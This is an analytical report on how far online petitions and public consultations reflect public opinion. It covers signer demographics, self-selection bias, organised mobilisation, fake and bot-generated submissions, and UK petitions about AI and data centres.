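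- Members of an assembly may change their minds because of the evidence or because of who selected it. On AI, this could decide whether an assembly's conclusions are worth more than a survey's.
- Governments may ignore an assembly's recommendations, and voters may reject them. Landemore expects proposals from citizens chosen by lot to be more acceptable to the public than those of politicians, while Achen points to referendums in which voters turned them down by wide margins.

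## Who signs e-petitions

Officials who run petition sites know little about the people who sign. The Bundestag keeps no statistics on signers' schooling or background, to protect their privacy. Researchers have had to survey users, analyse the record of who signed what, or infer a signer's sex from a first name. Each method covers a slightly different set of people, which explains some of the disagreement between studies.

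### People who start petitions

Several of the German surveys covered only people who submit petitions, a much smaller group than those who sign them. *Broadening Participation Through E‐Petitions* (Lindner and Riehm, 2011) reports a 2007 survey of 571 people who had petitioned the Bundestag in the traditional way and 350 who had used its new online system. The online petitioners were younger than the traditional ones and had even more formal education, but were still mostly men. Both groups were more politically active than the average German. Lindner and Riehm concluded that e-petitions seem to amplify existing inequalities.

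The Bundestag's technology assessment office repeated the survey at the end of 2009, and *Electronic petitioning and modernization of petitioning systems in Europe*, by Riehm, Böhle and Lindner, compares the two rounds. Among people who submitted petitions for publication online, the share under 40 rose from 34 to 45 per cent, about the same as in the population, and the share of men rose from 76 to 85 per cent. In 2009, 39 per cent had a university degree, against 12 per cent of the population, and 24 per cent belonged to a political party, against 3 per cent. About 72 per cent had contacted a politician or official to express an opinion, twice the national figure.

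*Petitioning the German Bundestag* (*Parliamentary Affairs*, 2017), a later and broader analysis, combined surveys of hundreds of petitioners with a representative population survey. It also found that online petitions attract younger people but do not make participation more equal. The petitions committee did not favour any social group among the petitioners, so the inequality arose before a petition reached it.

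These findings weaken the argument that petitions let anyone set the agenda, because the person who starts a petition chooses the demand. They are much weaker evidence about signers, because signing takes a few minutes, while starting a petition means finding the right authority and writing a case that staff will accept.

### Occasional and heavy signers

Puschmann, Bastos and Schmidt (2017), in *Birds of a feather petition together*, studied signers using records from the Bundestag's e-petition site. Between October 2008 and February 2013, 1.3 million users put 3.5 million signatures on 2,650 petitions. Users could sign any number of petitions, and one signed 1,981.

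| Petitions signed | Users | Share of users | Share of all signatures | Share of signatures on the 50 most-signed petitions | Women in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 898,614 | 68% | 26% | 35% | 48% |
| 2 to 23 | 410,200 | 31% | 49% | 56% | 36% |
| 24 to 118 | 12,377 | 0.9% | 16% | 7% | 29% |
| 119 to 1,981 | 1,323 | 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 24% |

The most active 1 per cent of users, about 13,700 people, gave a quarter of all signatures but only about 9 per cent of those on the 50 most-signed petitions. Much of that drop is due to the small size of the group. A petition needed 50,000 signatures for a hearing at the time, and all the heavy signers together could have supplied less than a third of them.

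Officials can mostly ignore heavy signers when reading one very large petition, but not when adding up signatures by subject to see what the public cares about. Heavy signers gave more than half of the signatures on labour petitions and about a sixth of those on health petitions, so a total for labour largely reflects the interests of a few thousand people.

Some heavy signers returned to the site regularly. Others signed 25 or more petitions in a day, on unrelated subjects, and then stayed away for months. Puschmann and colleagues suspect that these people were browsing and signing on impulse. A popular petition can also bring in visitors who then sign others. *On the Use of the E-Petition Platform of the German Bundestag* (Schmidt and Johnsen, 2014) found this effect in much the same data. A small petition's total may therefore depend partly on which other petitions were open that month.

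Heavy signing also occurs outside Germany. Half the signatures on Change.org came from 5 per cent of its users, according to research cited in *Power Users in Online Democracy* (Bermudez, Bright and colleagues, 2016). Bermudez and colleagues point out that this would matter little if heavy signers had the same priorities as everyone else, because they would only make those priorities more visible.

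In Germany the priorities differed. Puschmann and colleagues say that heavy signers were the main force behind petitions on digital rights, such as copyright and data protection, but their figures support a weaker claim. Heavy signers gave 19 per cent of the signatures on both the copy protection and full-body scanner petitions, roughly twice their average for the top 50. They gave under 4 per cent on the petition against blocking websites, which collected more than 134,000 signatures. Their largest shares, around a quarter, were on petitions about nuclear energy.

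At the other extreme, 85 per cent of the people who signed a petition to let Turkish tourists visit without a visa never signed another petition. The same was true of nearly two thirds of those who signed the midwives' petition for better pay. People in a trade or a community came to the site for one cause and left. A German petition on facial recognition might start with regular signers who care about digital rights, but if it passed the threshold, most of its signers would almost certainly be other people.

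### Education and political interest

Signing records show which petitions people signed but not how much schooling they had or whether they followed politics. For *Petitionen an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2020), Kahlisch and Oertel invited 7,000 randomly chosen users of the Bundestag's petition portal to complete a questionnaire, and 453 did. Only about 7 per cent of respondents had ever submitted a petition, so the survey mainly covers signers.

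About 80 per cent of respondents had a school-leaving certificate that qualified them for higher education, against 34 per cent of the population. Only 4 per cent had a migrant background, against 26 per cent. The difference in political interest was the most striking, with 88 per cent describing theirs as strong or very strong, compared with 39 per cent in a national survey two years earlier.

The survey's response rate was below 7 per cent, and people who care about politics are more likely to answer a parliament's email about petitions. The real gap in political interest is therefore probably smaller than the survey suggests, but non-response is unlikely to explain all of it.

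Less is known about Britain. Leston-Bandeira and Tacheva, in *Petition platforms must reach beyond the usual suspects*, describe petitioners to the UK Parliament as overwhelmingly people who already take part in politics, typically older, white and well off, but give no percentages. In their own research, they studied why other people don't petition. They ran focus groups with petitioners and non-petitioners, including people on low incomes and from ethnic minorities, and interviewed parliamentary officials and staff of community organisations.

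Everyone in the focus groups could name issues they felt strongly about. But the people from seldom-heard groups did not see those issues as political, and very few knew that they could petition Parliament. Even politically engaged people who had never petitioned mostly knew only of sites like Change.org. Poor literacy, limited English, disability, poverty and lack of a computer also made petitioning harder. Someone in this position who had lost a job to automation might be angry about it but never think of starting or signing a petition.

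Around a quarter of British adults have signed a petition to Parliament, according to the International Parliament Engagement Network's *Cristina Leston-Bandeira features in Committee Corridor podcast on parliamentary petitions*, so signers can't all belong to a small political elite. But the signers of most petitions are a tiny fraction of that quarter, and they could be far less typical of the public than the quarter as a whole.

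Australian evidence is more encouraging. In the 2010 Australian Election Study, a national survey, people from non-English-speaking backgrounds were less likely than others to sign paper petitions but no less likely to sign e-petitions, and low income was no barrier to signing online. Skills learned at work or in voluntary organisations did make people more likely to sign either kind.

### Do women sign less than men?

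The German studies of petitioners and portal users all find more men than women, but the size of the gap varies. Women made up about 44 per cent of all signers in the records that Puschmann and colleagues analysed, 34 per cent of respondents in Kahlisch and Oertel's survey, and an even smaller share in Schmidt and Johnsen's 2013 survey of 244 users. The records are the better guide to who signed in their period, because regular users of the site were mostly men and were probably more willing to answer questions about it.

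On Change.org, most signers are women. In *Gender and Political Mobilization Online*, Mellon, Russon Gilman and colleagues (2017) took a random sample of 3.9 million users across 132 countries and inferred each person's sex from their first name. The two name databases they used agreed 99.4 per cent of the time when both gave a confident answer. Women made up 57 per cent of users. Americans, who were 42 per cent of the sample and 62 per cent female, raise this figure. In the average country, women were 47 per cent of users.

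Men created 56 per cent of the petitions, but women created most of the ones that succeeded. In 71 of the 76 countries with enough data, men were a larger share of creators than of signers. Both men and women signed petitions created by women at higher rates. Because only 1.2 per cent of petitions succeed, signers' choices matter more than how many petitions each sex starts.

In the Australian survey, women were significantly more likely than men to sign both paper petitions and e-petitions. Even in Germany, women made up 49 per cent of the people who had ever taken part in a signature collection, but only 40 per cent of those who had joined a public political discussion, according to a 2008 population survey reported by Riehm and colleagues.

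Men start more petitions than women, both in Germany and on Change.org. Women sign about as often as men, or more often, when researchers count petitions of every kind, but they sign less often on the Bundestag's portal. The reason for this difference is unclear. It may be subject matter, since Change.org accepts petitions about local disputes and company behaviour that the Bundestag would turn away. German women volunteer more than men in schools, nurseries, health and social care, while men volunteer more in politics. If that carries over to petitions, one about AI tutors in primary schools would draw a different mix of men and women from one about data retention, and neither would show how men and women differ on AI in general.

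### Are signers young or old?

The age findings are harder to reconcile. Online petitioners in 2007 and 2009 were younger than people who petitioned by post. But about half the portal users in the 2020 survey were aged 46 to 65, compared with about a third of all people over 15. Only a fifth were 35 or younger. Leston-Bandeira and Tacheva describe British petitioners as older.

Kahlisch and Oertel's survey of users found that they tended to be older, but in their representative survey of internet users in Germany, people aged 16 to 35 were more likely than older people to have registered on the portal. Bermudez and colleagues noticed the opposite pattern in earlier research, where surveys on petition sites tended to find young signers, while some surveys of the whole population found older ones.

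The findings conflict partly because the studies compared different groups. In the early German studies, "younger" mostly meant younger than the people who wrote letters, nearly half of whom were 60 or over, rather than younger than the general population. The studies also covered different people. The early ones looked at people who submitted petitions, while the 2020 survey looked mostly at people who signed them.

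The remaining conflict, between two surveys in the same report, may be due to who replied. Young people may ignore emails from a parliamentary committee. In the population survey, only about 60 people said they had registered, too few to describe their ages with much confidence. Ageing among existing users does not explain the conflict, because only 18 per cent of those surveyed had joined the portal before 2017. Going online probably brought in some younger petitioners, but nobody has shown that signers as a whole are younger than the population.

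### Why large numbers do not cure self-selection

An official might accept all this and still feel that half a million responses must count for more than a poll of a thousand people. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 why they may not. Suppose a government posts a question on its website, asking whether companies should need a licence to train the most powerful AI models, and anyone may answer yes or no. The share of yes answers will differ from the share in the whole population by an error that Meng breaks into three factors:

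error = correlation between taking part and opinion × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of opinion

Here f is the share of the population that takes part. The correlation measures how much more likely people with one opinion are to answer than people with the other. The standard deviation measures how divided the population is, and for a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 0.5, when people split evenly. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for any set of honest answers, however people came to respond.

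If 550,000 of 55 million adults answer, f is 1 per cent and the middle factor is √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.95. If the country is evenly split and the correlation is 0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025. The website would then report 52.5 per cent in favour when the true figure is 50 per cent.

More than half a million volunteers have given the government about as much information as 400 people picked at random would, since a random sample of that size has the same typical error, 0.5/√400 = 0.025.

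A small difference in response rates is enough to produce this result, with 1.05 per cent of supporters answering and 0.95 per cent of opponents. Nobody could detect the difference from the results. The usual formula for a margin of error, applied to 550,000 answers, gives about 0.13 percentage points either way, so the official would announce with great confidence a majority that did not exist.

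Even if 5.5 million people, a tenth of all adults, responded and the correlation between people's opinions and whether they respond stayed the same, the result would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 4,400. Random samples are accurate because random selection keeps this correlation close to zero, whatever people's opinions are.

Meng's example was the 2016 American presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump, because Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their voting intention. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters, about 1 per cent of the electorate, would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400. He could calculate this only because the election revealed Trump's true share of the vote, and a question about AI licences would have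 no such check.

The German evidence gives little reason to expect a correlation of zero on any particular question, although it is possible. If the users whom Kahlisch and Oertel surveyed are typical of the 3.3 million people registered on the portal, the correlation between registering and having a certificate for higher education is about 0.2, forty times the figure in the example. An opinion that depends even loosely on education would then be somewhat correlated with registering too.

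### Petitions are worse placed than open polls

Unlike the imaginary website, which let people say no, a petition records only supporters, so treating it as a poll always gives 100 per cent in favour. If half the country agrees with the demand, that result is off by 50 points, the same error as polling one person at random. It would be 50 points whether the petition had ten thousand signatures or a million.

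A large number of signatures isn't a reliable sign of wide support, because the share of supporters who sign varies. It depends partly on campaigners' efforts, but German surveys suggest that it also rises with education and political interest. A demand that appeals mainly to graduates who read the news every day could therefore collect far more signatures than an equally popular one that appeals mainly to warehouse workers.

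### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters deal with unbalanced samples by reweighting, which means giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. If the Bundestag polled its portal users and 65 per cent of the answers came from men, a pollster could count each woman's answer about twice as heavily as each man's to give women their proper share of the result.

Weighting by sex corrects the imbalance between men and women, but not any difference between the women who answered and the women who didn't. If the women who answered were unusually interested in politics, weighting would make the answers of politically interested women count for more. The pollster could also weight for political interest if the questionnaire asked about it and reliable national figures existed. Adding traits removes the bias only if, among people who share all the measured traits, whether someone answers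 is unrelated to their opinion.

Weighting also can't do much for groups that are almost absent. Nine of the 453 portal users in the 2020 survey had only the basic school-leaving certificate, compared with about 30 per cent of the population. To match the population, each of the nine would have to be counted about fifteen times, so their opinions would represent those of nearly a third of the country.

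Professional surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree. Kahlisch and Oertel's population survey used a panel of volunteers, with quotas for sex, age, region and education. Of the respondents, 6.3 per cent said they had registered on the Bundestag's portal, but the number of accounts implies that at most about 4.6 per cent of people over 15 have done so. Some respondents may have misremembered. People who join survey panels are also likely to be keener on petitions than other people of the same age and education, and the quotas would not correct for that.

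Petition sites don't collect the traits of signers that a pollster would need. The UK Parliament's site publishes the number of signers in each constituency, which allows comparisons between places, but a low number could mean either few supporters or few people in the habit of signing. Better records would not solve a second problem, that everyone who signed said yes, but they could show who was missing. For example, an official with a petition about recruitment software could see whether any of the signers had applied for a job in the past year.

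## How organised campaigns raise signature counts

People can sign a petition only if they hear about it. A charity with a large mailing list can therefore collect many more signatures than a lone petitioner making the same demand, at the same level of public support. Mobilisation, or getting supporters to act, raises the share of supporters who sign, even if it persuades nobody new.

### The first day

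The best data on how petitions grow come from the UK government's petition site. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, recorded every petition's signature count hourly from August 2011 to February 2013. The 19,789 petitions collected 7.3 million signatures, but half never got more than one. Only 4 per cent reached 1,000, 0.7 per cent reached 10,000, and about 0.1 per cent, or some 20 petitions, reached 100,000.

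The successful petitions grew quickly from the start. Those with 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. The pattern was similar on the older Downing Street site, where 43 per cent of the petitions that passed 500 signatures did so on the day they appeared, according to earlier research cited in *Tweeting for the Cause* (Cihon, Yasseri and colleagues, 2021).

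Theories of collective action had predicted a slow start, followed by a surge once enough people had joined to convince the hesitant. Yasseri and colleagues found no slow start, even in hourly data, and describe the growth with a simple equation:

signatures next hour = signatures now × (1 + appeal × attention)

Each petition has its own fixed appeal. Attention depends only on a petition's age, and it falls quickly after launch. After ten hours it was down to 0.001, so a petition with 10,000 signatures and an appeal of 1 would gain only about ten more in the next hour. After 24 hours a petition's fate was "virtually set".

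Signatures at launch add more to a petition's final count than later ones because they have more time to attract others. If a petition is appealing enough to turn each launch signature into 20 by the end of the week, a petitioner who starts alone finishes with 20, while a charity that gets 1,000 members to sign immediately finishes with 20,000 and receives a written reply from the government. The real gap would probably be smaller, since members of one charity know many of the same people.

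This pattern doesn't prove that early promotion causes success, because a widely shared grievance would also spread quickly. Yasseri and colleagues acknowledge that some successful German petitions collected most of their signatures later. Their data are also more than a decade old, from a time when about half the site's users arrived through Facebook or Twitter.

The site's design can widen the gap. In March 2012, the government added a "trending" box to the home page, listing the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014) compared signing before and after the change. The daily total fell only slightly, from about 9,500 signatures to 9,300, but popular petitions received a larger share. Relative to its own recent average, the petition at the top of the list gained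 roughly 4 to 11 more signatures an hour than the one in second place.

Some visitors had evidently come to the site wanting to sign something and chose a petition from the list. A sponsor with a strong launch could therefore gain signatures from people with no prior interest in the cause and draw them away from petitions with weaker launches. The effect on the whole site was small because only about a fifth of active visits passed through the home page.

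### What an organisation adds

A charity with 100,000 email subscribers can collect 3,000 signatures in ten hours if 3 per cent of them sign in that time. Someone with 300 online friends would need all of them to sign and each to recruit nine others. Press contacts and a large social media following also help by putting the petition in front of many people while it is new.

More than 170 organisations backed End the Cage Age, a European Citizens' Initiative to stop farmers keeping animals in cages, and national authorities validated 1.4 million signatures. Split equally, each organisation would have had to collect only about 8,000. The organisations campaigned openly and lawfully, under rules that almost require a coalition because hardly anyone could find a million supporters across seven countries alone.

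About 1 in 320 EU residents signed. The share who object to cages could be many times larger, so good organisation doesn't imply that a cause lacks wider support. But a cause with equal support, backed by three small charities, might have fallen far short of a million signatures.

Individuals promote petitions too, not just organisations. Cihon and colleagues collected more than a million tweets linking to 11,706 UK petitions between July 2013 and March 2015. Among petitions with the same number of tweets, those with 10 per cent more people tweeting had about 15 per cent more signatures. The people at the centre of the network were mostly politically active individuals. Cihon and colleagues don't claim that the tweets caused the signatures, and tweets can't show how many people signed because a charity emailed them.

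### Mobilised, misled and invented supporters

Critics often call a campaign "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement, without asking what was fake. An organisation may mobilise real people who agree with the demand. It may mislead real people about what they are supporting or who is behind it. It may also invent supporters, by making up names or using real people's names without permission.

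A mobilised supporter's signature is as genuine as any other. A signature from someone who was misled is poor evidence of what that person thinks, and one from an invented supporter is evidence only of the campaign's methods.

Some campaigns are hard to classify as legitimate or deceptive. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that, when the Australian government consulted on vaping reforms, 26 per cent of submissions from individual e-cigarette users contained text from a template supplied by an industry-led campaign. The users were real and many probably opposed the reforms, so the industry had largely mobilised people who agreed with it. But respondents were supposed to declare conflicts of interest, and the industry avoided doing so by speaking through its customers.

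Campaigns can also supply nearly all the responses to a consultation. In a UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Counting those responses would mainly have shown officials which campaigns reached the most people.

### The fake net neutrality comments

The largest documented case of invented supporters comes from the United States. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, and received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General investigated and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*.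 Broadband companies had paid for nearly 8.5 million of them, along with half a million letters to Congress.

The broadband companies worked through a non-profit group called Broadband for America, which hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketing. These firms used gift cards and prizes to lure people into commenting, but nearly all of them fabricated responses, according to the investigators' report as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Some reused names they already held. Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication.

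Even if it had been run honestly, this scheme would have produced weak evidence of public preferences, because someone who agrees to a comment about internet regulation while trying to win a gift card may have no view on the subject.

Supporters of net neutrality also faked comments. Investigators traced 7.7 million of them to one college student who used automated software. They could not find the source of another 1.6 million submitted under fake names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The FCC's chair, Ajit Pai, already wanted to repeal net neutrality, so the industry's comments probably did more to help him justify the repeal than to change his mind.

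The same trade also supplied petition signatures. According to the Attorney General's press release, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2021), three of the firms had worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns, generating more than 3.5 million fake digital signatures for letters and petitions to legislators and officials. Fox Business' *'Secret campaign' used thousands of New Yorkers' identities without consent* reports that three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million to settle their cases and that three others later paid $615,000.

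### Bots and AI in recent campaigns

In late 2023, the UK government consulted on youth vaping and on banning the sale of disposable vapes. It concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (*Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, 2024). Officials noticed that the answers didn't follow the order in which the form presented questions to people. Many responses were also duplicates, sent in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

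The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that two public health researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, later obtained some of the data through a freedom of information request. Almost all the bots had opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes. Including the bots would have put 81.3 per cent of responses against the restrictions, whereas 79.6 per cent of the remaining responses supported them.

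Maani and Gilmore could not check the government's classification because the government withheld the technical data, and they don't know who sent the responses. The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but according to Bot Mutiny, the study doesn't specify what technology they used. The bots needed little intelligence, because they ticked boxes and left every free-text question blank.

In 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 written comments opposing proposed rules to phase down gas heaters, and its board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, which calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The consultant later said in a sponsored article that the emails "made a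 massive difference in turning the tide", though he had an interest in looking effective.

One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the people who replied were typical, the share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

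The Los Angeles Times, in a report reprinted by Government Technology, linked the comments to CiviClick's AI platform. According to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the rules to pass. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. Similar complaints have been made elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent comments submitted under their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails about a gas pipeline and found that the constituents named on them had not written them.

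The evidence that someone used people's names without permission is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the messages. The 2017 fraud did not need an AI text generator. AI mainly makes such campaigns harder to spot, because it can word every message differently and officials often look for duplicates.

AI can also help real people comment more than they otherwise would. Planning Magazine describes a British service that takes one person's objection to housing projects and submits it to every project under review. Each comment would express a real person's opinion, but a council that counted comments would overestimate the number of objectors.

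Signatures contain no text, so AI writing is of little use for faking them. A fraudster needs plausible names and contact details, like those the lead generators held. Fake signatures can also do more direct damage than fake comments. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies focus on the substance of the arguments, whereas a petition earns its reply or debate through the number of signatures alone.

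The count can also be wrong without any fake names. Until September 2026, the US government's comment site asked whether an attached file contained comments from more than one person. Anyone could enter a number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal that had received about 164,000.

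### Petitions written with AI

In 2023, Change.org gave petitioners a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. American, British and Canadian users got full access eleven weeks before Australians. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues used this delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026). They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024, measured how petitions changed in the three countries with the tool, and subtracted the change in Australia over the same weeks. This removes trends that affected all four countries, such as the general spread of chatbots.

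By one estimate, the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had it. The median petition grew from 110 words to 164, an increase of 49 per cent, and the average similarity between pairs of petitions rose by 23 per cent. Independent raters judged petitions from people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

But the share of these petitions that reached ten signatures did not rise. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The number of people writing petitions didn't rise either, so an influx of inexperienced petitioners can't explain the result.

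Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may feel less attached to a petition they didn't write and so share it less, that readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, or that the drafts may lack the local detail that makes a cause convincing. They did not test these explanations, but the first fits the UK data, in which a petition's total depends heavily on how many people hear about it in the first few hours, so better text doesn't help much if nobody shares the petition.

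The results apply mainly to small petitions. Ten signatures is a low threshold, and the study can't show whether AI helps a national campaign reach 100,000. The tool only drafted text, whereas current AI agents could also look for sympathetic groups and write to each one. That might help a lone petitioner more than a polished draft.

Greater similarity between petitions makes it harder for officials to recognise organised campaigns, even if totals don't change. If fifty petitions about AI in schools had used the same phrases in 2021, an official could reasonably have suspected a single campaign. Now they might come from fifty people who used the same writing tool.

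### What identity checks stop, and whom they deter

Officials can keep out fake signers by asking for proof of identity, but each extra check makes real supporters more likely to give up. "Every barrier that keeps bots out also makes it harder for real people", Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian after the vaping study.

| Check | What it stops | What still gets through | Who may give up |
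| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email address and postcode, as on the UK government's 2011 site | Careless double-signing | Someone with several email addresses | People without email |
| Name, postal address and email, as at the Bundestag | Some invented names | Someone using another person's details | People wary of giving parliament their address |
| Puzzles for humans and limits on each internet connection | Simple bots | Bots that solve puzzles or use many connections | People with poor eyesight, or who share a connection |
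| Checks by national authorities, as for the European Citizens' Initiative | Most invented people | Someone using another person's details | People unwilling to hand over more personal data |
| Electronic identity card | Nearly all fake signatures | Real people who misunderstand the demand | Anyone without such a card |

The number of people who give up on signing because of a strict check is hard to measure, since they leave no record. People whom petitions already miss are probably the most likely to give up. A strict check could therefore remove fake signatures but also make the real signers less representative.

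Strict identity checks can make the total less accurate. Suppose 5,000 of a petition's 100,000 signatures are fake. If a check removes all the fakes but also deters 20,000 real supporters, the total falls to 75,000, which is further from the true figure of 95,000 than the unchecked total was. Checks are more likely to help when fraud is common. In the vaping consultation, about three quarters of the responses were fake, so a check could have deterred many real people and still improved the count.

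Officials can also check afterwards, as they did with the vaping responses, without any extra effort from the people taking part. That check worked because the bots were crude, and Maani warned that future campaigns may be harder to catch. A parliament could also email a random sample of signers to ask whether they had signed. Few may reply, as the Californian regulator found when it heard back from only five of 172 people, although people might be more likely to answer if the petition site told them to expect a message.

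None of these checks helps people misled by a campaign, because those people are real and did sign. Telling them who is behind the campaign would help more. The UK vaping consultation required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did, but it did not ask about links to the vaping industry. A petition site could ask a similar question of the person who starts a petition and publish the answer, with no extra work for signers.

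### The pluralist reply

Pluralists, who see democracy largely as competition between organised groups, would object to treating mobilisation as contamination. People join unions, charities and professional bodies partly so that somebody will follow politics for them and tell them when to act. A nurse who signs because her union emailed her has not been manipulated, and without the email she might have learned of the proposal only after it became law.

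A large number of responses is not evidence of fraud. An EU consultation on vape taxes drew 18,480 responses and accusations that the tobacco industry had hijacked it. An opinion piece in The Critic counters that people respond when a measure affects their daily lives, and notes that 4.6 million people answered an EU consultation on daylight saving time in 2018. This is a good reason not to assume a conspiracy, but it doesn't show who prompted the 18,480 responses.

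Pluralists are right that officials should not discount a signature because a group asked for it. If they did, they would also have to discount the millions of signatures the Chartists collected. But pluralism works best when people on every side can organise, and some groups find that much easier than others. For example, illustrators who fear that AI will take their work have professional bodies to speak for them, while job applicants wrongly rejected by recruitment software don't know who the others are.

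AI companies can reach far more people than either group. Suppose a company whose chatbot has 20 million British users showed all of them a petition against a new licensing law. If one user in 200 signed, the petition would reach 100,000 signatures, enough for Parliament to consider a debate. Every signer could be a real person who sincerely opposes the law. An illustrators' union with 10,000 members would collect only 90,000 signatures if every member signed and brought in eight friends.

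## What petitions about AI show beside surveys

People have used the UK Parliament's petitions site to make demands about most parts of AI governance. The petitions from 2025 and 2026 in the table below have between 63 and nearly 45,000 signatures. A minister who read them as a ranking of public concern would conclude that people care a great deal about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, and barely care about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

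| Demand | Opened | Signatures | Date of count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium on data centres and grid batteries outside AI Growth Zones (no. 776949) | August 2026 | 44,825 | 4 December 2026 |
| UK-wide consultation before more AI data centres (no. 783905) | October 2026 | More than 39,000 | 28 November 2026 |
| Duty on AI firms to disclose training data (no. 765199) | April 2026 | 10,463 | 28 August 2026 |
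| Ban on new AI data centres (no. 776517) | August 2026 | More than 10,000 | 17 November 2026 |
| Protection of energy and water supplies from data centres | December 2025 | 356 | At closing, June 2026 |
| Treaty rules on military AI (no. 782836) | October 2026 | 212 | 4 November 2026 |
| Halt to building data centres | July 2025 | 181 | At closing, January 2026 |
| Citizens' assembly on AI (no. 716823) | March 2025 | 85 | At closing, September 2025 |
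| Global ban on superintelligence (no. 760674) | March 2026 | 63 | 3 June 2026 |

Several of these petitions had months left to run when the signatures were counted, so a small total means little without the date of the count. According to UK Parliament, a petition for independent impact assessments of data centres had 30 signatures on 7 August 2026, a day after it opened.

### What the signers of the larger petitions asked for

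The three large petitions about data centres make different demands. Cottle-Hunkin's *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS* calls for planners to stop approving data centres and large grid batteries outside AI Growth Zones, where the government is speeding up data centre construction. It also calls for local assessments of the effect on rural areas and an investigation into who is financing each proposal. Someone could sign it because they object to batteries on farmland, without ever having thought about AI.

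Lidstone's *Ban the construction of new AI data centres* would stop all new AI data centres, including those already approved. In *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, Pownall asks the government to consult the public on the environmental effects and on whether to restrict, pause or halt further building. A person could support that consultation and then use it to argue for more data centres.

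The three petitions have about 94,000 signatures in total, but these may come from as few as 44,825 people, because one person can sign all three.

All three petitions are about data centre buildings. Their creators mention water, electricity, wildlife, farmland and noise, and none of them asks for a rule about what AI models may do. A signer may use a chatbot every day and still not want a data centre in the next field. The petitions are relevant to AI governance because a ban on new data centres would limit how much computing power AI companies have in Britain, but the signatures are weak evidence of whether the signers trust AI.

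Creative work is the other subject on which petitions have passed 10,000 signatures. In *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asks for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, so that creators can negotiate paid licences. He says he is not rejecting the technology. A separate petition to ban using AI to make images, video and audio had 10,313 signatures in February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary data. An illustrator might sign both, although a ban would prevent her from earning the licence fees that Phelan's petition seeks.

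### Who promoted them

Robert Pownall's petition gives his name but no affiliation. He is the founder and chief executive of Protect the Wild, which campaigns mainly to end hunting, shooting and the persecution of badgers (Protect the Wild, *Empowering people to protect British wildlife*). *UK Government Rejects National Consultation on Environmental Impact of AI Data Centres* (Orwell, 2026) reports that the group launched the petition.

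Protect the Wild had the means to give the petition a fast start. In 2025, it told its readers that more than 140,000 people received its emails. The petition passed 10,000 signatures within three days. If all of those signatures came from the mailing list, about 7 per cent of the recipients signed.

It is less certain whether the group emailed its list about the petition. One link to the petition has the tag that Substack, the group's newsletter service, adds to links in emails. This suggests somebody promoted the petition in a Substack newsletter, but the tag doesn't identify the sender.

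The list probably can't account for the whole total, because 28 per cent of the recipients would have had to sign for the petition to reach 39,000 signatures without outside help. Signing also sped up late on, from an average of fewer than 800 signatures a day between 29 October and 22 November to about 1,700 a day over the next six days. The government published its refusal on 23 November, which may have annoyed people into signing. Press coverage may have helped too. Le Monde Informatique's *Le Royaume-Uni rejette une pétition réclamant l’interdiction de nouveaux datacenters* (2026) had brought the refusal to ban new AI data centres to the French trade press by 27 November. Or the group may have appealed to its supporters again.

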